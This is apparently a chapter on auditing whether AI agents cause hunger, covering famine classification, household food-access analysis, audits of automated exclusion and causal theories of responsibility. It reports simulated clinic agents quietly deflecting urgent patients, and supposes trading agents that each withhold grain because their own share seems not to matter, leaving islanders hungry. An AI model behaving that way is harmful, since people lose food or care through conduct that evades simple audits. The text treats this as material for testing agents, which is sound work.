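Rent needs a different calculation, because a family can't respond to a 3% increase by renting 3% less of its flat. It has to move or pay the increase, often by spending less on other things. For a tenant with $250 a month left for food, an extra $25 in rent cuts the food budget by a tenth, even if food prices have not changed. A tester who looked only at grocery prices would miss this loss.

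## Finding the people who have lost access

To measure how software changes prices, a tester has to know which firms use it, and firms rarely disclose this. A tester can instead start by finding people who are getting less food, medicine or care than they need, and then look for the cause. This can reveal harm from agents that nobody knew were operating, as well as harm that never raised a price, such as a distributor's agent cutting deliveries to a rural clinic. But most of the people found this way will have lost access because of drought, war or government decisions.

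### How analysts classify hunger

Governments, UN agencies and charities use a common scale for hunger, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). In each country, a working group of analysts meets two to four times a year to compare household surveys with evidence on prices, conflict and disasters, and to agree on a phase for each area. The table gives some of the main cut-offs in the IPC's technical manual. The survival deficit is the share of a household's most basic needs that it cannot cover.

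| Phase | Situation of households | Survival deficit | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Can meet food and other essential needs | None | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials | None | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Eat too little, or sell essential assets to eat | Under 20% | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
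| 4 Emergency | Have large food gaps, or avoid them only by extreme measures | 20–49% | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
| 5 Famine | Have almost no food and no way left to get it | 50% or more | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area is in famine only if it meets three conditions, according to *What is the IPC?* by FEWS NET (the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a monitoring service that depends on US government funding). At least 20% of people must have an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition must reach 30%, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Analysts classify a famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence for all three conditions, and "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two and the third is likely.

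In the grain district of 100,000 people, the third condition means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month. A famine classification would therefore come far too late to be a test of AI agents. Phase 3 is a better alarm, because the manual calls for urgent action from that phase on.

The death threshold has also drawn criticism. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports on a study in *The Lancet* that argues mass starvation can go unclassified for long periods because deaths have not reached the threshold. One of the researchers, L.H. Lumey, says the thresholds suit rural African settings but not middle-income cities. The arithmetic supports this concern, since the famine threshold is almost 7 times the normal death rate in a population where 11 in every 1,000 people normally die each year. In a younger or healthier population where 4 in every 1,000 die,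 it is 18 times.

The phase assigned to a whole area can also hide severe hunger in a small group, because it is the most severe phase that at least 20% of the area's people have reached. If 15,000 labourers in the grain district were in Phase 4 and everyone else was eating well, the map would show the district below Phase 3. Losses caused by markets often fall on particular occupations, as they did on Bengal's fishermen, so the tester should ask for the number of people in each phase, broken down by how they make a living.

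### Exchange rates and price alerts

Famine analysts now routinely calculate Sen's food exchange rate, usually as the amount of grain that a day's wage or a goat will buy. In Somalia, the amount of red sorghum that a goat would buy fell by 7% between November and December 2025, to 12% below its five-year average, according to FEWS NET (2025).

The rate can show who loses most from a price rise. FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) reports that red sorghum in the Somali city of Baidoa reached a record 21,984 shillings a kilogram in May 2026, 119% above the five-year average. A labourer whose wage was still at its five-year average could buy 54% less sorghum than usual. In some other towns, livestock prices were up to 95% above average. A herder who could sell goats at that premium and buy sorghum at the Baidoa price would have got only 11% less sorghum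 than usual for each goat.

But a good exchange rate helps only people who have something to sell. Drought had left Somali herders with few animals fit for market, and labourers on failing farms had little work. In Sen's formula, both the quantity sold (*q*) and the exchange rate had fallen. A tester therefore needs to record days worked and animals sold as well as prices.

Price alerts are simpler, because they flag any market where the price has risen unusually far. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics (2026) recorded 18 critical and 10 heightened alerts for food prices in May 2026, up from 2 critical and 8 heightened in April 2025, according to the bureau's *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report Issue 3* (2025). The bureau also tracks the price of water, which some households have to buy. In one district, a 20-litre can of water cost 135% more in May 2026 than six months earlier.

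Governments have used price alerts since at least the 1880s, when British officials in India began drawing up Famine Codes that treated a food price more than 40% above normal as one sign of famine. Such alerts work only if someone acts on them. In 1943 the price of rice in Bengal rose far beyond that level, but the provincial government never declared a famine under its code. By contrast, Somalia's monitoring supported the first activation of a national preparedness plan in February 2026, which released $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026).

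### Working out what a household can still obtain

Most poor households have several sources of food and income, so a single exchange rate measures only part of their access to food. *The Household Economy Approach*, a 2000 manual from Save the Children UK, points out that a crop failure or price rise is easy to observe, but its effect on people's access to food is much harder to explain. To explain that effect, analysts have to know how people normally make a living, what they have saved and what they exchange for food. The approach in effect calculates Sen's entitlements for real groups of households.

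Boudreau, Lawrence and colleagues, in *The Practitioners' Guide to the Household Economy Approach*, describe the method. Fieldworkers map zones where people make a living in similar ways, then divide each zone into wealth groups. Through interviews, they establish how much food and cash each group normally gets from each source over a year. When a shock occurs, analysts estimate how it changes each source and add what the household could gain by coping, such as selling an animal. They then compare the total with two thresholds:

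- The survival threshold covers minimum food energy, the cost of preparing food, and water if people have to buy it.
- The livelihood protection threshold also covers health care, schooling, seeds or veterinary drugs, and basics such as clothing.

A hypothetical household needs 60 kg of grain a month and spends 300 rupees on fuel and water. It grows 12 kg of the grain itself and normally earns 3,300 rupees from 22 days' work. When grain costs 50 rupees a kilogram, the household's survival threshold is 60 × 50 + 300 = 3,300 rupees. Schooling, medicine and seed cost another 400 rupees.

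| | Normal month | Grain at 80 rupees | Grain at 80 rupees and four fewer days' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of home-grown grain | 600 | 960 | 960 |
| Wages | 3,300 | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| Total | 3,900 | 4,260 | 3,660 |
| Survival threshold | 3,300 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Shortfall as a share of the threshold | None | 16% | 28% |
| IPC phase this would suggest | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The price rise alone puts the household in crisis, and losing four days' work makes it an emergency. If the household then sold a goat for 900 rupees, its shortfall would drop to 11% that month, but it would have one fewer goat to sell the next month.

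This breakdown helps investigate AI agents because it shows which source of food or income failed. If the main cause was the price of grain, the tester can look at who was buying grain. If the household lost its customers, the tester can look at who stopped buying from it. If a ration stopped, the tester can look at who decides on rations.

Outdated baselines are a weakness. The IPC manual accepts baselines up to ten years old where livelihoods have not changed much, or five years old in unstable places. If a flour mill's agent has since moved its orders from smallholders to large farms, an old baseline will still count those sales as smallholder income, and the analysis will miss the harm the tester is looking for.

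### Why official figures may be too low

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that IPC analysts underestimate hunger, based on nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Many aid donors suspect that analysts exaggerate hunger to attract money. The researchers tested this concern after hearing it in interviews with more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts.

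For 1,849 of these assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used, such as how varied people's diets were and how often they skipped meals. These indicators often disagree, so the researchers took a simple average for each area. By this measure, 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, but the working groups had counted 226.9 million, missing more than one in five. Using the worst indicator in each area instead raised the total to 488.2 million. These totals count some people more than once because the working groups assessed the same areas repeatedly.

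The researchers also found that working groups put 46% more areas just below the 20% line between Phases 2 and 3 than a smooth distribution would predict, and too few just above it. This pattern is suspicious, but it accounts for only about 6.5% of the estimated undercount. The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more, possibly because working groups become cautious when the evidence is mixed.

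An average of survey indicators can be wrong, and local analysts may have good reasons to discount one of them, but dropping any single indicator did not change the result. Analysts may also have lowered their figures because they expected food aid to arrive. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was weak.

The pattern around the 20% line is a particular problem for a tester. If agents' trading pushed the share of people in crisis from 18% to 22%, a cautious working group might record 18% both times, and the tester would miss the harm. The tester should therefore use the underlying surveys wherever possible.

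Many places have little usable data. The World Bank reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the 2026 *Global Report on Food Crises* had no usable data on acute hunger. The World Food Programme interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. FEWS NET went offline from January to June 2025, after the US government paused foreign aid. If there was no alarm for an area, the tester should first check whether anyone was still collecting data there.

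### Forecasting food crises with machine learning

Forecasts could fill some of these gaps. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) assembled monthly data on food prices, rainfall, vegetation, conflict, displacement and past hunger survey results for districts and provinces in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. They trained models to predict whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later, and tested them only on months after those used for training.

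Each model's score combines precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of crises it detects, across every possible alarm threshold. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of cases that are crises. In areas whose status changed over time, the best model scored 0.87 on IPC classifications and 0.84 on FEWS NET's, where guessing would have scored very roughly 0.50 and 0.35. The models that could handle missing data did nearly as well without an area's previous classification, which is encouraging for places where assessments have stopped.

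The models did much worse where crises are rare. Scores were nearly perfect in Yemen and South Sudan but weak in Mali and Burundi. Even with over 11,000 test cases in Nigeria, the models scored only 0.43 there. This weakness matters because parts of Nigeria are among the places of highest concern in FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026). The models also could not reliably predict when an area would fall into crisis or reach Phase 4. The forecasts would therefore be least reliable if AI agents caused hunger in a district that had been well fed.

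The strongest predictor of a crisis was the level of local food prices, and a model's estimate of the risk rose sharply once prices were 1.5 standard deviations above normal for the season. This doesn't show that high prices cause crises, because prices may be high in places that are poor, remote and badly governed, and those places have more crises anyway.

To estimate causes, Machefer and colleagues compared unusually bad months with other months in the same area. They counted a month as a shock if, for example, rainfall was at least one standard deviation below the area's norm. For each area and month, they calculated

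*μ*₁ − *μ*₀ + *D*(*Y* − *μ*₁)/*e* − (1 − *D*)(*Y* − *μ*₀)/(1 − *e*),

and then took the average. *D* is 1 if there was a shock, and *Y* is 1 if the area was in crisis three months later. *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the predicted chances of a crisis with and without the shock, and *e* is the predicted chance of the shock itself. The difference *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ is the model's estimate of the effect, and the other terms correct it using what happened. The average comes out right if either the crisis predictions or the shock predictions are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

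| Shock | Rise in the chance of a crisis three months later (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conflict events, by two different databases | 1.7 and 4.9 |
| Dry soil | 2.2 |
| Low rainfall | 1.9 |
| High temperature | 1.4 |
| Spike in local food prices | 1.0 |
| High level of local food prices | No detectable effect |

If 200 districts all had a price spike, about two more would be in crisis three months later than without the spikes. That is an increase of about one percentage point, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. The estimate is also an average across places where most people have savings and places where many are close to the subsistence floor, and a spike probably does far more damage in the second group.

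The effects are causal only if the researchers measured everything that affects both the shock and the crisis. For prices, they adjusted for conflict, weather and economic growth, but an export ban or a change in farm employment could have affected both prices and hunger without being captured by those variables. Their own check suggests that this is a real danger, because with the IPC classifications, an unmeasured factor that made both the shock and the crisis 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely could explain away the effects. Some of the price data are also model estimates, which may not show a sudden jump in a market that nobody visits.

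Even a perfect estimate would show only that price spikes lead to crises. Finding out whether AI agents had caused a spike would require the kinds of comparison that economists used for petrol and rent.

### Alarms that turn out to be false

Hunger warnings, like collusion screens, produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 districts are in crisis, and a warning system catches 80% of the crises but wrongly flags 10% of the other districts. It will raise 8 true alarms and 19 false ones, and miss 2 crises, so only 30% of its alarms will be correct. If 100 of the districts were in crisis, it would raise 80 true alarms and 10 false ones, and 89% would be correct. This is largely why the forecasts of Machefer and colleagues look so much better in Yemen than in Mali.

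An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. With 8 true alarms in 27, a response is worth its cost if the loss it prevents in a real crisis is at least 27/8, or about 3.4, times that cost. Sending a survey team easily meets that test, but importing thousands of tonnes of grain may not, so the sensible first response is to visit all 27 districts. If the survey confirms 90% of real crises and 10% of false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first alarm, about 7 true alarms and 2 false ones will remain. The visits will not find the 2 crises the alarm missed, so the team should also check a random sample of the other districts.

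Before drawing any conclusion about whether AI agents caused the losses of access that the survey finds, the tester has to compare how often agents trade in the flagged districts with how often they trade in all districts. If agents trade in 20 of the 27 flagged districts (74%) and in 150 of all 200 districts (75%), then the districts where they trade are no more likely to be flagged than the others. The tester should also check whether people began to lose access before the agents arrived.

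It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. In June 2026, FEWS NET warned of a risk of famine in several parts of southern Somalia, including the camps for displaced people in Baidoa, if flooding later in the year was extreme. In November, IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) reported that the risk in Baidoa had receded because the severe flooding had not happened. The people in the camps were still in Phase 4 (Emergency). The warning was about what would happen after extreme flooding, so a season without it does not show whether the warning was right.

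Successful warnings can also look wrong. Hope Michelson, who worked on the study of undercounting, told UC Santa Barbara's news service that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong", because aid arrives and prevents the crisis. Anyone scoring a warning system should therefore record what aid reached each district, so that crises prevented by aid are not counted as false alarms.

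### People turned away by automated systems

People can also lose access when a ration, benefit or care service stops, even if market prices do not change. This is a transfer failure. The best evidence on automated checks comes from the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, where the government added biometric identity checks to the subsidised food programme. The checks used Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to stop people from diverting grain by using false identities.

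*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used large randomised and natural experiments to study the reforms. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. Jharkhand had about 33 million people at the 2011 census, so this was roughly one person in 20. The figure includes people who lost access only temporarily, so it does not show how many were without benefits on any given day.

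Randomisation lets researchers compare whole populations in areas with and without the checks, including people who have stopped coming to the ration shop. The government's accounts could not have shown the harm, because if shops hand out 10% less grain after a reform, they record the same saving whether the checks removed false names or turned away hungry families.

Software can also reduce care for people who remain on a programme. In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could receive, a judgement nurses had previously made. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers for the recipients sued, and the case revealed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the system because it had not given the public proper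 notice of the change.

Neither system was an AI agent. The ration shops checked identities, and Arkansas's software applied a fixed formula to an assessor's answers. An agent that handles applications could also ask for documents, interpret the answers and propose alternatives, which makes exclusion harder to recognise. In the simulated clinic, agents put off some urgent patients with a waiting list or self-care advice, and an audit that counted only formal refusals would have missed them.

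### Auditing the people who were refused

An auditor needs a list of everyone who should have had access, preferably one made before the system started, because records of the people the system serves can't show whom it wrongly excludes. Suppose 100,000 people were on a district's ration list when an agent took over renewals. A year later, 91,000 receive rations, the agent has refused 6,000, and 3,000 never completed the renewal.

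The auditor draws separate random samples from the people who were refused and those who dropped out, visits the people sampled, and checks whether they still qualify. Sampling from the whole list would be inefficient, because a sample of 500 would contain only about 30 refusals.

| | People | Sample | Still eligible in the sample | Estimated number wrongly excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
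| Refused | 6,000 | 300 | 90 | 1,800 | 1,490–2,110 |
| Did not complete renewal | 3,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,290–1,710 |

About 3,300 eligible people have lost their rations, and an audit of refusals alone would have missed almost half of them. The auditor has to try hard to find everyone in the samples, because people who have moved away in search of food are the hardest to trace and the most likely to have suffered. The samples also leave out people who never got onto the original list, so the auditor should survey randomly chosen homes as well.

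Reviewers who check eligibility should not know what the agent decided, because they may defer to it. The auditor can also submit the same application to a copy of the agent several times. If the agent approves it on four attempts out of ten, the original refusal depended partly on chance. The auditor can then change one detail at a time, such as the applicant's language or whether they have a fixed address, to see which details affect the decision.

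To learn how much harm the refusals do, the programme can approve a random selection of the applicants the agent would have refused. After a few months, the auditor compares what this group is eating with what the remaining refused applicants are eating. Some of those without rations will have found work or help from relatives and stayed above the subsistence floor. The effect of losing the ration is the difference between the two groups in the share of people below the floor.

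## Deciding whether one contributor among many was a cause

Suppose a boat takes grain to an island of 1,500 people once a week. Ten AI purchasing agents, each working for a different trader, normally send one tonne each to the dock. The boat sails only if it has at least five tonnes to carry, which is enough to give every islander about 480 g a day. One week all ten agents predict a price rise and withhold their grain, so the boat stays in port and the islanders go hungry. Any six of the agents would have caused the shortage by withholding their grain, because the other four could have sent only four tonnes.

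Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a contributor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the contributor's action. If any one of the ten agents had sent its tonne, the boat would still have been four tonnes short, so by this test none of them caused the shortage. This problem, where the harm would have happened even if any one contributor had acted differently, is called overdetermination.

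The but-for test fails here partly because the outcome is all or nothing. If the boat sailed with whatever arrived, each withheld tonne would deprive the islanders of 2,500 daily rations of 400 g, and every agent would be a but-for cause of that loss. An investigator should therefore measure harm in amounts where possible. But the losses attributed to each agent may not sum to the total harm. Here they come to ten tonnes, although the island needs only five. Markets also have real thresholds, such as the point at which a shop closes or a government bans exports.

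The but-for test can still identify an earlier cause. Suppose six of the ten agents run on the same model, and an update to that model made them withhold grain. Without the update, they would have sent six tonnes and the boat would have sailed. The developer's update is then a but-for cause of the shortage, although none of the six agents is.

### Sufficient sets and structural equations

In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") to deal with overdetermination. Under this test, a contributor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to cause the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Agents 1 to 6 withholding their grain is enough to keep the boat in port. Without agent 1, the set contains only five agents, which is not enough, so agent 1 is a cause. The same reasoning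 makes each of the other nine a cause.

The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), which concerned businesses' insurance claims for losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers argued that the cases of illness near any one business made no difference, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them. The court held that each case of illness was a cause of the restrictions. It gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so its decision does not settle who would be liable for a market shortage.

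For the NESS test to work, "sufficient" has to mean enough to produce the harm, and not merely enough to infer it. A very high grain price on the island may be enough to infer that the boat did not sail, but it did not keep the boat in port. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that structural equations, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for this purpose, can express the NESS test correctly. A structural equation specifies how one variable depends on others, including what would happen if someone changed them. For the island, let *wᵢ* be 1 if agent *i* withholds its grain and 0 if it sends it. The shortage *S* is then

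*S* = 1 if *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₁₀ ≥ 6, and 0 otherwise.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl used such equations to define causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the original definition, which in simplified form has three conditions:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- The investigator can change other variables so that the harm depends on the event. The harm must still follow if the event happens, but not if it doesn't.
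- The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

If agents 7 to 10 had sent their grain, agents 1 to 6 would still have caused the shortage. But if agent 1 had then sent its tonne too, the boat would have sailed with five tonnes. Agent 1 is therefore a cause, and the NESS test gives the same result. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of NESS always agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet them.

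Structural equations are especially useful when one event prevents another. Suppose five tonnes of grain are waiting at the dock. Agent A buys all of it at 9:00, and agent B's order for the same grain arrives a minute later and fails. A is not a but-for cause of the shortage, because B would have taken the grain instead. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the answer depends on what the model includes. Both A and B are causes if the model includes only the two orders and the outcome, but only A is a cause if it also includes whose order succeeded. The investigator can then keep B's order unfilled, as it was in reality, and remove A's order, in which case there is no shortage. Chockler and Halpern make this point with an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and only the first rock hits it.

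*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposes a stricter version of the definition, in which the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. At least five agents would have had to send grain for the boat to sail, so under this version any five agents together are a cause, and each agent is only part of one. The difference matters little to an investigator of the island shortage, because anything that is part of a cause in the stricter version is also a cause in the original. The paper does not prove that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful.

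### How close each agent came to deciding the outcome

All these definitions give a yes-or-no answer. A trader who withheld one sack can count as a cause just as fully as one who withheld a thousand tonnes, if the sack completes some sufficient set. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of responsibility,

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the contributor. On the island, four other agents must send their grain before agent 1 becomes decisive, so *k* is 4 and each agent's degree is 1/5. If only six agents had withheld grain, each would already have been decisive and would have had a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, each voter has a degree of 1/6, but if the result is 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1. According to Chockler (2016), in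 *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

The degrees add up to 2 in the case with ten agents and to 6 in the case with six. They don't have to add up to 1 because each measures how far one agent was from being decisive, and several agents can be equally close. Dividing the harm into shares that add up to the whole requires a different method.

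If a seventh agent joins six that are withholding grain, the degree of each of the six falls from 1 to 1/2, even though their behavior has not changed. A regulator that set fines in proportion to the degree would therefore give firms an incentive to do harm in larger groups.

The degree can also fail to show that one contributor matters more than the others. Suppose a town needs three tonnes of grain, and traders A, B and C are withholding one, one and two tonnes. To prevent a shortage, C and either A or B must release their grain. All three traders have a degree of 1/2, because each could prevent the shortage with one other trader's help, even though only C is indispensable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a three-player example of the same form.

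### Contributions too small to notice

Philosophers have long argued about whether people act wrongly when their own contribution makes no difference. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same time, when either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. On the island, any five agents could have prevented the harm this way, so there are 252 equally small groups. Parfit recognised that his rule needed a further claim for cases like this.

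His example of the harmless torturers makes the problem harder. As the New Statesman recounts it, each torturer turns a dial by one small step for each of 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference that one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. A grain market could work the same way. A thousand agents might each raise prices just enough to cut the intake of 1,000 people by 0.1 g a day, which is a few grains of rice. Together they would cut each person's intake from 500 g to 400 g a day. At the invented death rates used earlier for a village, expected deaths over a season would rise from 15 to 40, so each agent would add 0.025 deaths on average.

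That average does not prove that every agent did harm. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that a tiny change in something that causes harm may not change the harm. For example, raising the sea by a trillionth of a metre may not make a flood any worse. Similarly, a person might cope equally well with 500 g and 499.9 g.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that some of the small steps must matter. If we asked a victim after each step whether they were in pain, they would say no at the start and yes after the thousandth step. Their answer must change at some point, so at least one step makes a difference they can feel. If nobody knows which step it is, each torturer takes a small chance of causing a large harm. For food, the argument does not require the victim to feel the difference, since a person's risk of death can rise before they notice any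 change.

### Thresholds and buffers in supply chains

Kagan applies the same reasoning to shopping. A butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered. Whether a customer made a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens, every customer made a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would have ordered only once. If it sells 67, no customer did. A customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

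Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, answers that buyers often know more than this. Suppose a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would trigger those 5,000 extra shirts only if it brought sales to exactly 18,001, and the chance of that is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is almost zero. Budolfson argues that unsold stock at every stage of a real supply chain acts as a similar buffer. Nefsky adds that if one butcher orders fewer chickens, the distributor may look for another client, and the farm may produce as many as before.

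Economic data on large changes in demand count against this as a general claim. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite an estimate that American farms produce about 0.76 more chickens for each extra one that people buy. If a million extra purchases have that effect on average, they cannot all have an effect near zero. A particular purchase could still be unusually ineffective, but only if the buyer knew the national total very precisely. Isaacs and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 10 million chickens (one standard deviation) in a total of 9.6 billion. The chance that the total falls within any particular range of one million is then at most about 4%, and the expected effect of one purchase is at least

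0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens.

The 2 is a cautious upper limit on how many chickens each of the million purchases adds on average.

Isaacs and colleagues also reject the idea that long supply chains absorb the effect of a single purchase. If each purchase had only a 1% chance of affecting the farm, a million purchases would have only 1% of their expected effect, which contradicts the data. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, add that a shopper who knows a buffer exists still doesn't know how close it is to running out. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's purchase does no harm usually imply that everyone's purchases together do none either.

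These replies are convincing for a shopper in a national market, but Isaacs and colleagues accept that Budolfson is right about the T-shirts, where buyers know that sales are far from the threshold. The island can resemble either case. An agent there is decisive only if exactly five of the other nine withhold their grain. The table assumes that each of the others decides independently.

| Chance that each other agent withholds | Chance that exactly five of the nine do | Expected number of islanders left short by one agent's decision |
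|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 369 |
| 80% | 6.6% | 99 |
| 95% | 0.06% | 0.9 |

If all ten agents withhold, the average is 150 islanders per agent. The expected effect of one agent's decision is well above that average when the outcome is in doubt, and almost zero when the shortage is nearly certain.

AI agents may know more than a shopper does. Kagan accepts that his argument fails for a customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. A purchasing agent with live data on stocks and orders could be in that position. Each of the ten agents could correctly calculate that sending its grain would not help, and all ten would then withhold their grain. A tester who scored each decision only by its expected effect would pass every agent, so the tester should also score what happens when all the agents follow the same policy.

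Nefsky raises a different problem, that judging acts by their expected effects may condemn too much. In her climate example, one woman drives a large car for fun on most Sundays, while another lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If two of their drives produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, anyone judging by expected effects must judge those drives alike. By the same reasoning, a speculator who buys a tonne of grain does as much expected harm as a small bakery that buys a tonne. Expected effects can help estimate the harm from a purchase, but they can't explain why the speculator deserves more criticism.

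### Why a cause may not deserve blame

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

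Suppose one of the island's traders thought there was an 80% chance that too few others would withhold grain to cause a shortage, a 10% chance that exactly five would, and a 10% chance that all nine would. The trader's degree of blame is

0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.12.

An investigator may instead ask what the trader should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known and checked. Similarly, the trader might have learned by asking the supplier that all ten agents ran on the same model. If learning this raised the trader's estimate of the chance that all nine others would withhold grain to 95%, with a 5% chance of no shortage, the degree of blame would be 0.95 × 1/5 = 0.19. The chance of a shortage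 rises from 20% to 95%, but the degree of blame barely changes, because a trader who expects everyone to withhold grain also expects not to be decisive. An investigator should therefore report how foreseeable the shortage was as a separate figure.

Parfit withdrew his appeal to the effects of groups in a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He argued that only individuals can be blamed, and that blame depends on what each had reason to believe. In one example, ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Closing either of two gates has an equal chance of saving all ten or none, while closing a third would certainly save nine. The rescuer should close the third gate, even though one of the others would have saved all ten. Likewise, a trader who stores a moderate amount of grain when a bad harvest is likely can have acted well even if the harvest turns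 out normal.

Blame also depends on duties. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of their definitions. Under those definitions, two of the island's traders could have the same degrees of responsibility and blame even if one had a contract to supply the island and the other was free to sell elsewhere. The developer and the traders may also have had a duty to test how the agents behave together, since no single agent could have prevented the shortage by the time it acted.

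Human decisions can come between an agent's action and the harm. If agents' purchases raise the price of grain and a neighbouring government then bans exports, both the purchases and the ban may be but-for causes of the hunger that follows. Courts sometimes hold that a later choice, if free and deliberate, relieves the earlier actor of responsibility, but they are less likely to do so if the choice was foreseeable. A manager's approval of an agent's order matters only if the manager could realistically have refused it. A manager who approves 400 orders a day and has never rejected one adds little to the agent's decision.

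A government's failure to respond can also be a cause. Suppose the island's government has a grain reserve large enough to feed everyone and does not open it. People then go hungry only if at least six agents withhold their grain and the reserve stays shut. Opening the reserve would have prevented the harm on its own, so the government's degree of responsibility is 1. Each agent is still a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

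The same calculation gives a degree of 1 to any stranger who owned a ship and enough grain. The equations alone can't be used to tell the stranger from the government, which is one reason to add assumptions about what normally happens, as Halpern does. People expect a public reserve to open in a shortage, but not a stranger to send a ship. The government may still not deserve blame if it had no warning or no way to deliver the grain. The British war cabinet had been warned about Bengal in 1943, but any estimate of how much more food it could have sent has to account for the shortage of ships.

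### What an investigator can find out

| Test | What the investigator needs to know | What a real market can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | What would have happened without the contributor | An estimate from similar markets or a simulation |
| NESS | Who withheld grain, and how much was enough to cause the shortage | Stocks and orders, if firms disclose them; the amount needed is usually an estimate |
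| Halpern–Pearl | The same facts, the order of events, and how each party responds to the others | The order of events from transaction times; an estimate of the responses |
| Degree of responsibility | How many others had to change | A range that depends on the estimated threshold |
| Expected effects | The chance that one decision changes the outcome | A range based on past orders and stocks |
| Blame | What the firm knew, what it should have checked, and what duties it had | Test results, messages and contracts, if they survive |

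The threshold is often the hardest of these facts to establish. On the island, the captain can say how much grain the boat needed, but in most markets nobody knows the threshold, because the price at which people go hungry depends on their wages, savings and other sources of food. Each agent's degree would have been 1/3 if the boat's minimum load had been three tonnes instead of five, and 1/8 if it had been eight, so an investigator should calculate the degree for every plausible threshold and report the range.

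Chockler and Halpern also show that the degree can be very hard to compute in a complicated model, because the investigator may have to search a huge number of combinations of changes. The calculation is easy for the island only because the agents are interchangeable, so counting them is enough. For a market with thousands of different agents, an investigator may have to group similar ones.

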